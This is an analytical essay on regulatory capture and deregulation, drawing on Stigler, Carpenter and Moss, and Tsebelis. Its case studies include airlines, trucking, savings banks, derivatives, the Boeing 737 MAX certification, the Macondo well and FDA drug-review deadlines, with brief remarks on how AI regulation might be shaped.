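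The effect of an agency's silence depends on the type of permit. An understaffed agency lets more projects through under a general permit, but delays projects that each need a specific permit. Developers who need specific permits may therefore lobby for more agency staff, or for a deadline after which silence counts as approval. The deadline would cost the government less than more staff, but projects would get much less scrutiny.

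### Keeping rivals out

Stigler expected every industry with enough political power to seek control over who may enter its market. A cash subsidy is less appealing because the industry has to share the money with any newcomers it attracts. By Stigler's figures, for example, limits on oil imports cost American consumers about $5 billion a year, although $2.5 billion in cash would have been equally attractive to the industry. Refiners preferred the limits because they would have had to share the cash with new refiners.

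An industry can also use rules against a competing industry. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the railroad. Safety seems unlikely to explain the difference.

Licensing is an obvious tool for this purpose, because practicing a licensed occupation without a license is a crime. Stigler tested the idea on 11 occupations, from barbers to physicians, by asking whether states licensed an occupation earlier where it was larger and more concentrated in cities, and so better placed to organize. All nine statistically significant effects were in the expected direction, but more than half of the effects were not significant, and Stigler admitted that the results were "not robust". In a separate comparison, licensed professions had higher incomes than unlicensed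 ones and worked less often for businesses, which would have had a reason to oppose licensing. But the licensed group included physicians and dentists, while the unlicensed group included musicians and reporters. Because incompetent physicians do more harm than incompetent musicians, a government that cared only about safety might have chosen to license similar occupations.

A rule can also protect the public and keep out rivals at the same time. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) relays Peltzman's later point that rules with real health or safety benefits can still favor large firms. Proving that a new drug is safe and effective is so expensive that established companies can afford it far more easily than small ones. The Dodd-Frank financial reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but the reforms' costs led many small banks to leave the market.

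*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) uses Olson and Stigler to argue against new laws written for AI. Dickinson expects companies like Google and Facebook to shape such laws to their own advantage, and would rather rely on long-standing general law against fraud and other harms. This worry is reasonable for a future license for AI models. But a company with enough influence to write new rules in its own favor probably has enough to weaken old ones too, and passing fewer laws would not prevent that.

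### Corrosive capture and how to prove it

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) use the term "corrosive capture" for an industry's weakening of the rules that govern it. They observe that the capture people have worried about in recent decades is mostly of this kind, and has little in common with the barriers to entry that concerned Stigler. In the 1990s and early 2000s, for example, two federal bank regulators used pre-emption, in which national law overrides state law, to free the banks they supervised from state mortgage rules. Carpenter and Moss suspect that firms find it easier to unite behind lower costs for all of them than behind a barrier that helps some and hurts others.

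The two kinds of capture call for different remedies. Repealing a rule that only keeps out rivals helps consumers, but if an industry has weakened a rule that protected the public, repeal would give the industry more of what it wanted. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, where the rule still does more good than harm, from strong capture, where the public would be better off if the rule were repealed or completely replaced. Suppose the ten firms' lobbying cuts what their clean air rule costs them from $10 billion to $6 billion, and cuts its benefits to the public from $20 billion to $12 billion. The public has lost $8 billion of benefits, but the rule's benefits still exceed its costs by $6 billion, so this would be weak capture.

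Carpenter and Moss think people diagnose capture far too readily, and they ask anyone who alleges it to do three things:

1. Give an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could show to be wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's.
3. Show that the industry intended this and acted on it, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change.

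In an 1892 letter, the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. He predicted that the commission regulating the railroads would come to share their views. Scholars have long quoted the letter as proof that the railroads captured the commission, but it proves only that one well-connected lawyer expected this to happen.

A rule that suits an industry may have lasted for other reasons. The economist Kip Viscusi noted in 1992 that large textile firms no longer wanted changes to a rule on cotton dust once they had paid to comply with it. He inferred that they valued the rule as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia, broad public support or the difficulty of changing American policy could also explain why it lasted.

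The third requirement is the hardest to meet, because firms seldom write down an intention to harm the public. Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard may miss some real cases. The standard is also hard to apply to the EPA's proposal on public notice for minor air permits. Data center developers would benefit, but an administration that wanted more data centers might have proposed the change without any lobbying. The neighbors' loss would be the same in either case. Studies that measure business influence try to separate the effect of lobbying from what officials already wanted.

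### Why repeal is hard and an exemption is easier

*Veto Players* (Tsebelis, 2002) defines a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is needed to change policy. The number varies a lot between countries. Greece has one, its parliament. The United States has three (the House, the Senate and the president), although a two-thirds vote in both chambers can override the president. A bill to repeal an American law usually has to get through a committee as well, and most bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, so a repeal can be blocked at roughly five veto points.

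Suppose a repeal has a 50 percent chance of passing each of the five steps, independently of the others. Its chance of passing all five is (1/2)^5, or about 3 percent. If its supporters try once a year for 20 years, their chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − (31/32)^20, or about 47 percent. An exemption that needs only one agency's consent would have a 50 percent chance on each try.

| Attempts | Repeal (five vetoes) | Exemption (one veto) |
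|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 50% |
| 5 | 15% | 97% |
| 20 | 47% | over 99.9% |

Veto players often agree with one another, contrary to the assumption of independence. Under a rule in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000), a veto player whose preferences lie between those of the others adds no protection, because that player will accept any change the others accept. For example, a French president from the same majority as parliament does not affect what can pass. If all five American veto points always agreed, a repeal would have a 50 percent chance on the first attempt instead of 3 percent.

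Repeal attempts also aren't independent. Suppose the political climate is friendly to repeal half the time, when repeal has a 90 percent chance of passing each veto point, and hostile the other half, when the chance is 10 percent. The average chance at each veto point is still 50 percent, but the first attempt now succeeds about 30 percent of the time, and 20 attempts in the same climate raise that only to about 50 percent. Repeal then depends much more on elections than on the number of attempts.

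People who want a change also choose what to propose and where to propose it. Tsebelis notes that President Clinton's ambitious health care plan failed, while small changes were possible later. In France, President Mitterrand refused to sign government ordinances, so the opposing majority in parliament passed the same measures as ordinary laws, which he couldn't veto. Similarly, opponents of an American rule can go to an agency when Congress is deadlocked.

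Even after an agency grants an exemption, someone can sue to overturn it. If courts upheld half of all exemptions, the chance of winning one that survives on the first attempt would fall to 25 percent, which is still eight times the chance of repeal.

Veto points protect whatever policy is in place, good or bad. Tsebelis argues that where a legislature can't easily change the law, bureaucrats and judges act more independently of it. If an agency grants a generous exemption, Congress would need to get a new law past the same five vetoes that protect a statute from repeal to close the loophole.

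Policies that rest on executive decisions tend to swing back and forth, since the next administration can often reverse them through the agency alone. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, gives two examples. The American government revoked its 2023 executive order on AI and replaced it with one that favored deregulation. In 2023, a council of financial regulators tightened its process for singling out firms whose failure could endanger the financial system, then proposed in 2026 to undo part of that. Neither move changed the underlying statutes.

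### What these theories predict

If these theories are roughly right, exemptions and hollowing out should be more common than repeal, because they need fewer people's consent and let a politician please an industry without openly abandoning everyone else. Comparing how much protection people lost by each route would test this better than counting cases, since agencies make thousands of small decisions for each law that Congress considers. Repeals should also come in bursts, when one party controls most of the veto points or a crisis leads the people who control them to agree.

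Rules are likely to last longest when the people who benefit from them are organized. Suppose a data center would take $20,000 from the value of each of 300 nearby homes, while pollution from its turbines would cost three million people downwind $2 each. Each group would lose $6 million in total, but the homeowners will probably fill a public hearing, while most of the people downwind will never hear of the project. Zoning hearings are therefore likely to be harder to weaken than regional air rules. Licensing rules for doctors are likely to be even harder to weaken, because the profession already has associations, money and a strong interest in keeping out competitors, including AI products.

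A rule can also last because it protects a monopoly, so its survival doesn't show that it does much good. The theories would be doubtful if Congress often repealed well-defended rules while the parties shared power, or if many rules with scattered, unorganized beneficiaries stayed unchanged and effective through decades of heavy lobbying.

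## Deregulation by statute: airlines, trucking, savings banks and derivatives

Between 1978 and 2000, Congress removed or loosened federal controls on airlines, trucking companies, savings banks and dealers in derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price or fate of something else. Most airlines and truckers fought to keep their controls and lost. The savings banks and derivatives dealers wanted looser rules and got them, and only these two cases ended badly. Stigler's theory that industries obtain the regulation they want therefore fits the financial cases much better than the transport ones.

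### Airlines, 1978

From 1938 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between American states and what they could charge. The board effectively shut out new national airlines for 40 years, according to Borenstein and Rose's *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?* (2014). An existing airline that wanted to fly another's route had to show that it wouldn't harm the airline already there. In the late 1960s Continental asked to fly between Denver and San Diego. It sued the board after eight years of obstacles, according to the Library of Congress (2022).

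The board's stated reasons for its choices could be made up after the decision. An essay from the Hoover Institution describes how J. Michael Roach, a lawyer at the board, had to justify a route award knowing only the winner's name. He made up reasons, and the board didn't change a word.

The board did not control airlines that flew only within one state, so their fares could be compared with those of the airlines it did control. In 1965 the law professor Michael Levine pointed out that the cheapest flight from Boston to Washington cost $24.65, while an airline that flew only within California charged $11.43 between Los Angeles and San Francisco, using the same kind of plane. The California route was only 59 miles shorter.

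High fares didn't make the regulated airlines especially profitable. Since they couldn't compete on price, they competed by flying more often, which left their planes emptier. In the early 1960s, planes on California's unregulated routes were more than 71 percent full, at least 15 percentage points above the big airlines' average on regulated routes. When the board raised fares to help the airlines, they added flights, and the extra money went to flying empty seats.

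Economists had criticized airline regulation since 1949, but it became a political issue only in 1975, when Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings organized by Stephen Breyer, a law professor then on his staff. Most airlines, airports and aircraft makers opposed deregulation, according to *Impacts of Airline Deregulation* (Peterson 2018). But United, the largest airline, broke with them in 1975, complaining that the Civil Aeronautics Board had given it almost no new routes in eight years. The pilots' union, which had a lot to lose, employed no full-time lobbyist.

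The Civil Aeronautics Board was the first veto point to give way. Its chairman under President Ford, John Robson, approved discount fares in 1976, and the economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter appointed in 1977, went much further. By the time Congress voted, blocking the bill would have left the airlines dependent on whoever ran the board next, without preserving the old system.

Under the Airline Deregulation Act of October 1978, an airline had to be "fit, willing, and able" to fly a route but no longer had to show that the public needed the service, according to Kansas State University's *Major Provisions of the Airline Deregulation Act*. The act also phased out the powers of the Civil Aeronautics Board and closed it by 1985. Closing the board made the change hard to reverse, because a later president could not tighten regulation by appointing a stricter chairman.

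### Did passengers gain?

Inflation-adjusted airline fares per mile fell by 2.1 percent a year in the decade before 1978 and by 2.0 percent a year in the decade after, so the later drop alone is weak evidence that deregulation lowered fares.

Borenstein and Rose use a better comparison. Shortly before deregulation, the board adopted a formula for setting fares from costs, and the Department of Transportation has kept it up to date. In 2011 actual fares were about 26 percent below the formula, saving passengers about $31 billion that year. However, the formula assumes that planes are 55 percent full, and in 2011 they were 83 percent full. Spreading the cost of each flight over the extra passengers lowers the formula fare by 27 percent, to slightly below what passengers actually paid, which eliminates the whole saving.

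That adjustment probably goes too far. Planes flew half empty under the board partly because airlines couldn't cut prices to fill seats. Fuller planes are therefore largely a result of deregulation, and some of the savings should count in its favor. Passengers as a group very likely gained, but the amount is uncertain and they got less legroom. Nearly a third of economy passengers in 2011 paid more than the formula fare.

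Competition was hard on the airlines. By 1984, 47 new airlines had joined the 23 established jet carriers, and 48 airlines left the industry between 1984 and 1987 alone. Most estimates of airline workers' losses are around 10 to 15 percent of their wages. Small cities protected themselves better. Congress gave them subsidized flights, which were supposed to end in the 1980s but were still subsidized when Borenstein and Rose wrote.

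Opponents had warned that airlines under pressure to cut costs would also cut back on safety. Borenstein and Rose find no evidence that they did, and accident rates kept falling. But Congress had freed prices and routes while leaving safety regulation in place, including the certification of new aircraft (which regulators later weakened by delegation, without a repeal). The airline case therefore provides very little evidence about what happens when a government stops safety inspections.

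### Trucking, 1980

The Interstate Commerce Commission had controlled trucking routes and rates since 1935. Trucking firms had more to lose from competition than airlines did. Borenstein and Rose cite estimates that regulation produced extra profits of about 15 percent of revenue for carriers that combined several customers' freight in one truck.

The Teamsters union and the American Trucking Associations opposed trucking deregulation, but they lost in much the same way as the airlines. Ford asked for legislation in November 1975 and appointed members of the Interstate Commerce Commission who favored competition, and Carter appointed more. The commission began to loosen its own rules, and Congress followed with the Motor Carrier Act of 1980. According to Econlib, an online economics library, the two groups' strong opposition did prevent a complete repeal.

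The 1980 act kept route licensing but shifted the burden of proof. Before, an applicant had to convince the commission that the public needed a new service. Afterwards, anyone who objected had to prove that the service would be against the public interest, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Time to Complete Trucking Deregulation*. Suppose the evidence clearly favors two of ten applications, clearly counts against two and is inconclusive for the other six. The commission would approve two under the old rule and eight under the new one. A government could make environmental permits easier to get in the same way, without changing the standards they enforce.

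*A Fairer Shake*, in the trade magazine Overdrive, reports that trucking firms filed more than 18,700 applications for new routes and that freight bills fell by 10 to 20 percent. The Trucker, another trade publication, reports that hundreds of carriers went out of business and drivers' pay fell sharply. The recession of 1982 may have caused some of this. Elizabeth Dole, the transportation secretary, blamed it for the industry's worst year since the 1930s, but many analysts disagreed. Congress later removed most of the remaining controls and abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission at the end of 1995.

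### Why two strong industries lost

The standard account is Derthick and Quirk's *The Politics of Deregulation* (1985), which covers airlines, trucking and telecommunications. Derthick and Quirk were struck that powerful industries and their unions "fought as hard as they could to protect their industries" and still lost. According to Notice & Comment's *Remembering Martha Derthick & The Politics of Ideas*, their explanation was that elite opinion had converged on reform. Economists had published the case against the rules years earlier. When inflation became an urgent problem in the 1970s, politicians needed to do something about prices, and experts had already worked out a proposal for deregulation. Both Ford, a Republican, and Carter, a Democrat, adopted it.

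Other scholars give more weight to money. Peltzman (1989), in *The Economic Theory of Regulation after a Decade of Deregulation*, tried to reconcile deregulation with the theory that interest groups shape the rules, and pointed to changes in what the groups stood to gain. This explanation fits airlines fairly well, because they had competed away most of the profits that regulation might have given them, and the largest airline had come to support deregulation. It fits trucking less well, because trucking companies were still earning extra profits from regulation in the 1970s. Robert Litan, in *Planes, Trains, and . . . Trucks*, argues that interest-group theory explains the deregulation of air cargo and railroads, where the companies wanted it, but not of passenger airlines or trucking.

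Borenstein and Rose doubt that any of these explanations fully accounts for why airline deregulation happened in 1978 rather than earlier or later. Ideas seem to have led to the airline and trucking bills, while interest groups influenced what the bills left alone, such as flights to small cities and part of the trucking rules. If Derthick and Quirk are right, a rule's defenders can't rely on being well organized to save it once both parties believe that the rule is holding the country back. By the same reasoning, AI firms couldn't rely on being well organized to get their way if both parties came to believe that AI is dangerous.

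### Savings banks, 1980 and 1982

Savings and loan institutions, or thrifts, took deposits and lent most of the money to home buyers at rates fixed for decades. This was safe while interest rates were stable. When rates rose sharply in the late 1970s, a thrift might earn 7 percent on its old mortgages while paying 11 percent on new deposits, a loss of $4 a year on every $100.

The thrifts wanted permission to make other kinds of loans so they could earn more. Laws signed by Carter in 1980 and Ronald Reagan in 1982 gave them that permission and phased out the legal ceiling on the interest they could pay depositors. The veto points offered no protection because the politicians who controlled them supported the laws. Taxpayers would eventually pay, but few of them had any reason to follow a banking bill.

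Wider powers were dangerous because the government insured the deposits. Suppose a thrift's owners have only $1 million of their own money left in it, and they make a loan that is equally likely to gain $10 million or lose $12 million. On average the loan loses $1 million. But if it fails, the owners lose only their $1 million and the insurer covers the other $11 million. On average, then, the owners gain $4.5 million and the insurer loses $5.5 million. The depositors have no reason to object, since their money is safe either way.

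Only capital requirements and examiners limited such loans, and the government weakened both. It reduced the capital that thrifts had to hold and let them use accounting methods that made their capital look larger. The number of examiners did not grow with the thrifts' new powers, and in some years it fell. *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis*, by Curry and Shibut in the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) review, lists these among ten causes that scholars have given for the collapse.

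At the end of 1986, 441 thrifts were insolvent even by their own books, and another 533 had tangible capital of no more than 2 percent of their assets. Together they held 47 percent of the industry's assets. The fund that insured them was insolvent too, so regulators lacked the money to close many of the failed thrifts promptly. Congress first committed taxpayers' money in August 1989.

By the end of 1995 the government had closed or otherwise resolved 1,043 thrifts. Curry and Shibut put the total cost at $152.9 billion, of which taxpayers paid $123.8 billion and the industry $29.1 billion. Some published figures run as high as $500 billion, often because they add decades of interest on the money the government borrowed. Curry and Shibut reject this method. A $100,000 house still costs $100,000, even if the family that buys it pays more than $300,000 over a 30-year mortgage at 10 percent.

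The $124 billion is the public cost of the whole crisis, and deregulation caused only some of it. High interest rates had already badly damaged the thrifts, regional economies slumped, and in 1986 Congress withdrew tax breaks that had supported commercial real estate. Curry and Shibut don't divide the cost among these causes. Still, thrifts that were already insolvent had the strongest reason to gamble, so giving them new powers and fewer examiners was an especially bad response.

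### Derivatives, 2000

Farmers use derivatives to fix a price for next year's wheat, and companies use them to protect against changes in interest rates. Two parties arrange an over-the-counter derivative privately instead of trading it on an exchange. One type, the credit default swap, resembles insurance because the seller promises to pay if a borrower defaults.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a federal regulator, exempted many of these contracts from its rules in 1993, on the understanding that each was tailored to its two parties. By the mid-1990s the contracts were increasingly standardized, as Public Citizen's *Unregulated Derivatives Trading* describes, and it was no longer clear that the exemption covered them. In May 1998 the CFTC, under its chair Brooksley Born, published a list of questions about whether the market needed more oversight, but proposed no new rules.

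Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, Federal Reserve Chairman Alan Greenspan and Arthur Levitt, who headed the Securities and Exchange Commission, publicly objected even to that on the same day. In October, Congress barred the CFTC from writing new rules on the subject until the following spring. Born left in 1999, and later that year a working group of the same agencies urged Congress to exempt most of the market permanently. Congress did so in the Commodity Futures Modernization Act of December 2000, passed as part of a large spending bill. The act also pre-empted state regulation of the contracts.

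In 2011 the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress had set up to explain the 2008 crisis, concluded that over-the-counter derivatives had "contributed significantly" to it and called the 2000 act "a key turning point". The commission gave three reasons. Credit default swaps helped to sell risky mortgage securities by making them look safe. They also multiplied the losses by allowing investors to place many bets on the same mortgages. And when house prices fell, nobody knew which firms owed what to whom. The insurer AIG had sold swaps on $79 billion of mortgage securities without having to set aside reserves, and the government committed more than $180 billion to rescue it.

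Six of the ten commissioners supported these conclusions, including Born, who was in effect judging a dispute she had lost in 1998. In a later article, Born (2013) again blamed decades of deregulation and the failure to regulate new markets for making the financial system fragile.

Three of the four dissenters, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas (2011), replied in *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis* that derivatives did not cause the crisis. They blamed the people and institutions that lowered lending standards, gave bad securities high ratings and bet too heavily on housing. They pointed out that large financial firms failed in Britain, Germany, Spain and Iceland, often under stricter rules than America's. But they conceded that some investors used derivatives to magnify their bets, and that ineffective regulation contributed to AIG's failure. The fourth dissenter, Peter Wallison,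 blamed government housing policy.

The European failures show that the American law wasn't necessary for a financial crisis, but it may still have made this one worse. AIG is good evidence that swaps did.

It is less clear that the 2000 act was decisive. The commission itself found that regulators had "ample power in many arenas" and chose not to use it. The Federal Reserve, for example, could have set stricter standards for mortgages but didn't. Even with authority over swaps, the CFTC might well have done nothing after Born left. But under the act, regulators who later became worried about the market would have needed permission from Congress to act. After the financial crisis, Congress brought most of the market under regulation in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010.

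The role of lobbying is also uncertain. The commission counted $2.7 billion of federal lobbying by the financial sector between 1999 and 2008, but most of that spending came after the act and covered every subject that banks care about. Greenspan did not need to be persuaded, because he had long believed that sophisticated traders could police one another. Corrosive capture is therefore plausible but unproven by Carpenter and Moss's standard.

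### Price controls and risk controls

| Law | Most firms' position | What it loosened | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines, 1978 | Opposed | Control of routes and fares | Probably cheaper travel, many bankruptcies, no loss of safety |
| Trucking, 1980 | Opposed | Control of routes and rates | Freight bills down 10–20 percent, lower pay for drivers |
| Thrifts, 1980 and 1982 | In favor | Limits on lending and deposit interest | 1,043 thrifts closed or resolved, $124 billion public cost |
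| Derivatives, 2000 | In favor | Oversight of private contracts | A disputed part in the 2008 crisis |

The effects of lifting price controls are visible within a year or two, since passengers notice and complain if fares rise. Lifting controls on risk can look like a success at first, because a reckless loan counts as a profit until the borrower stops paying. The thrifts' insurer became insolvent four years after the 1982 law, and the financial crisis came nearly eight years after the derivatives act. By then the firms had collected their profits, and many of the politicians who voted for the laws had left office.

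Airline and thrift failures also differed in who bore the losses. When the airline People Express failed, most of the loss fell on its investors and employees, who had chosen to deal with it. The thrifts' losses fell mainly on taxpayers, who had made no such choice. A firm that can pass its losses to outsiders has a reason to want less oversight than even a well-informed public would accept.

The distinction between controlling prices and controlling risk isn't always clear. The ceiling on deposit interest was a price control, but ending it put financial pressure on the thrifts and gave them a reason to gamble. Freeing prices seems safest when regulators keep monitoring the risks, as the aviation regulator did and the thrift examiners did not.

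Most approvals that data centers need resemble the thrift rules more than the airline rules. An air permit limits harm to people who aren't party to the project, including illness that might take decades to appear. But some licensing rules resemble the Civil Aeronautics Board's. If a state required a company to prove that the public needed its new AI product before the state would consider whether it was safe, the airline experience would be a good argument for dropping that requirement.

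Four cases are too few to establish a general rule. If good and bad outcomes were equally likely regardless of the industry deregulated, both transport cases would turn out well and both financial ones badly one time in 16. That would be modest evidence of a pattern if the cases had been picked at random, but they are famous because of how they turned out. They also come from one country within 22 years, and the transport reforms influenced each other.

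Congress acted in all four cases, so they can't show how often campaigns for deregulation fail. *The Politics of Deregulation* has a chapter on the movement's limits that covers natural gas prices, air pollution, wages on federal construction projects, milk and shipping.

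## Reviews weakened while the law stayed: aircraft, offshore drilling and drugs

A government can leave a safety standard alone and still change who applies it, how long they have and who pays them. American law required official approval for the Boeing 737 MAX, for BP's Macondo oil well and for every new drug. Two 737 MAXs crashed, killing 346 people, and the explosion at Macondo killed 11. Faster drug approval has probably saved some lives, but whether it has also caused deaths is still disputed.

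### How Boeing came to check its own aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify the design of an aircraft before airlines can fly it. For more than 50 years the FAA has delegated part of this work to people in the industry, as regulators in other countries also do. One reason is that a manufacturer's engineers know its aircraft better than the agency's staff do.

Under the older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers to act for it. Many were company employees, and they dealt directly with a contact at the agency. In 2005 the FAA created the Organization Designation Authorization program, which gave this authority to the company itself. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes how Boeing then chose its own representatives, about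 1,500 of them. They acted for the FAA, but Boeing paid and supervised them, and Boeing managers stood between them and the agency's specialists. An engineer who had worked under both systems told The Seattle Times that engineers used to know they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would, and that this check was gone.

The FAA intended to delegate routine work and keep anything new or dangerous for itself. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks on the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91.

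The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers, six of them senior. If each engineer had spent 1,800 hours a year only on supervision, each Boeing representative would have received about 29 hours a year. The actual time available was lower because the engineers also had their own certification work.

### What the FAA didn't learn about the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without pilot input. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down during normal flight.

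Boeing had evidence that this could be deadly. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Several of Boeing's representatives knew about the test, but no rule required them to tell the FAA, and the committee found no evidence that they did.

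In June 2013, Boeing employees discussed how to describe the MCAS software. According to the minutes, if they emphasized it as a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". They decided to present it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, and one of the representatives agreed. Boeing's lawyer later told the committee that the team had simply chosen to keep the name MCAS, but the minutes limited that name to internal use.

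Another representative asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In 2016 a representative asked what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly. Colleagues reviewed the second concern, found no real violation of a requirement and made minor adjustments. Neither concern reached the FAA.

In March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to push the nose down at low speed. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove references to MCAS from the pilots' manual, and FAA officials who didn't know about the redesign agreed. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps. According to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020), the Department of Transportation's inspector general faulted Boeing for not submitting certification documents on the changes.

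On October 28, 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit worked out how to cut power to the controls that MCAS was moving, and the plane landed safely. The next day the same aircraft took off with a different crew, who didn't know what had solved the problem. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and all 189 people aboard died. On March 10, 2019, another faulty reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing 157.

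An international panel of regulators concluded that FAA specialists would probably have spotted the danger if they had known the details of MCAS. But Courthouse News reports that FAA staff involved in test flights knew of the redesign, while the certification engineers and the people responsible for pilot training did not. So delegation explains only part of the failure, because the FAA also failed to pass on what some of its own staff had learned.

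The Department of Transportation inspector general's later audit, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process and that the FAA still misunderstood the software. Two senior Republicans on the House committee had also stressed that the process was followed, and blamed assumptions that needed to be re-examined (Air Freight News, *Ranking members Graves & Graves statement on the DOT Inspector General's Boeing*, 2020). This is a fairly good defense of the individual officials, but it makes the process look worse.

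### The 2018 law came too late to cause the crashes

*Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021) explains that Congress had long encouraged delegation. In response to a 2012 law, the FAA set up a committee to suggest improvements to certification. An FAA manager and a Boeing employee co-chaired it, and the agency's resulting plans included expanding the delegation program.

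The FAA Reauthorization Act of October 5, 2018 went further. As the notes to the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* show, it required the FAA to "delegate fully" each function listed in a company's approved manual. The FAA could limit a function only if an inspection or investigation after the delegation showed that safety required it. It then had to help the company regain full authority. Congress had shifted the burden of proof in much the same way for trucking in 1980, but a mistake there meant only that the market had one more trucking company than it needed.

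AirInsight's *Congress has created a costly international patchwork quilt* (2019) cites a New York Times report that Boeing and the rest of the aerospace industry had lobbied for the law. The law played no part in the approval of the 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified 19 months earlier under the older rules. But it gave the industry even more control over its own reviews 24 days before the first crash. Congress repealed these provisions in December 2020.

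### The well that needed no review of its own

The Minerals Management Service, part of the Department of the Interior, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year in royalties and other payments, and regulated the safety of their drilling. Stopping a dangerous well could therefore reduce the revenue the agency was responsible for collecting.

NEPA applied to offshore drilling. The Congressional Research Service's *The 2010 Oil Spill* reports that the agency addressed the environmental effects of the Macondo well four times, in two full impact statements, a shorter assessment and finally a categorical exclusion. A categorical exclusion covers a type of activity that an agency has decided in advance will normally do no significant harm, so each project of that type does not get a detailed review.

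The early reviews covered a five-year leasing program and the sale of leases across a large area. Legal Planet's *New NEPA Procedures for Offshore Drilling* (2010) calls the oil spill analysis in these reviews cursory and over-optimistic. When BP submitted its plan to explore at Macondo, the agency applied the exclusion, so nobody checked whether the earlier spill analysis held for that well. The exclusion dated from the 1980s, before drilling in very deep water was common, and Macondo lay under almost 5,000 feet of water.

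The Department of the Interior explains that an agency must look for unusual circumstances that would make an excluded project risky. But federal law gave the Minerals Management Service only 30 days to decide on an exploration plan, and a full impact statement usually takes a year or more, so the exclusion was the easiest way to meet the deadline.

The agency had a much more alarming estimate in its own files. BP's separate spill response plan considered a blowout of up to 162,000 barrels a day, while the government later estimated that the actual blowout released roughly 60,000 a day. The plan also listed walruses among the wildlife of the Gulf of Mexico, where none live, so it seems unlikely that anyone at BP or the agency had read it closely.

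On April 20, 2010, the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded while its crew was temporarily closing the well. Eleven crew members died, according to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Report Regarding the Minerals Management Service's National Environmental Policy Act Policies, Practices* (2010). Oil flowed from the well for 87 days.

A fuller NEPA review probably wouldn't have saved the 11 people who died. The immediate causes were failed cement and a misread pressure test, which an environmental study of the site would not have examined. A fuller review might have reduced the spill, because officials who took the risk of a large blowout seriously could have asked how BP would stop one. According to ARCUS, the presidential commission on the disaster found that neither industry nor government was prepared to contain a blowout in deep water.

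Safety regulation might have prevented the explosion, but it was weak too. The agency had no rule requiring the pressure test or specifying how crews should interpret it. The commission also said the agency had been trying since the early 1990s to make companies adopt formal safety management systems. The industry resisted, and the agency still hadn't finished the rule when the rig exploded.

### Drug reviews with a deadline

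Dependence on industry money can also improve a review. In the late 1980s the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had too few reviewers for new medicines, and applications often took more than two years. Patients with AIDS and other fatal illnesses were among those demanding faster decisions.

Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies pay a fee with each application. The FDA used the money to hire reviewers and in return accepted deadlines. By 1997 it was to act on 90 percent of standard applications within 12 months and 90 percent of those for especially important drugs within six. It later cut the standard target to 10 months. The fees expire every five years unless Congress renews them, and before each renewal the agency negotiates its goals with the industry. The legal standard for a safe and effective drug didn't change.

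A 2002 report by Congress's audit office, now called the Government Accountability Office, found that the median approval time for standard drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001.

The FDA can meet a deadline without approving a drug, by rejecting the application or asking for more evidence. But a reviewer with doubts and a week left must either find a convincing reason to refuse or approve the drug, and the company will contest a refusal.

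Daniel Carpenter, who co-edited the book on regulatory capture with Moss, tested whether this matters. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. They first found that approvals had bunched up just before the deadlines. They then looked at what happened once the drugs were on sale:

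| Later problem | Odds for drugs approved just before the deadline, relative to others | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 times | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| Severe ("black box") warning | 4.4 times | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Maker discontinued a dosage form | 3.3 times | 1.5 to 7.5 |

If 2 in 100 other drugs were withdrawn, odds 5.5 times as high would mean that about 10 in 100 drugs approved just before a deadline were withdrawn. The intervals are wide because few drugs had these problems, so moving one or two of them between the groups could change the result substantially.

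The FDA economist Clark Nardinelli and two colleagues replied in the same journal that the link was no longer statistically significant once they had corrected errors in the data. Carpenter's team acknowledged mistakes and published a correction, but maintained that the main pattern held. The original figures are therefore best read as indicating the direction of any effect, not its size. A 2012 study by Carpenter and three other colleagues again found bunching before deadlines and more safety problems among the bunched drugs.

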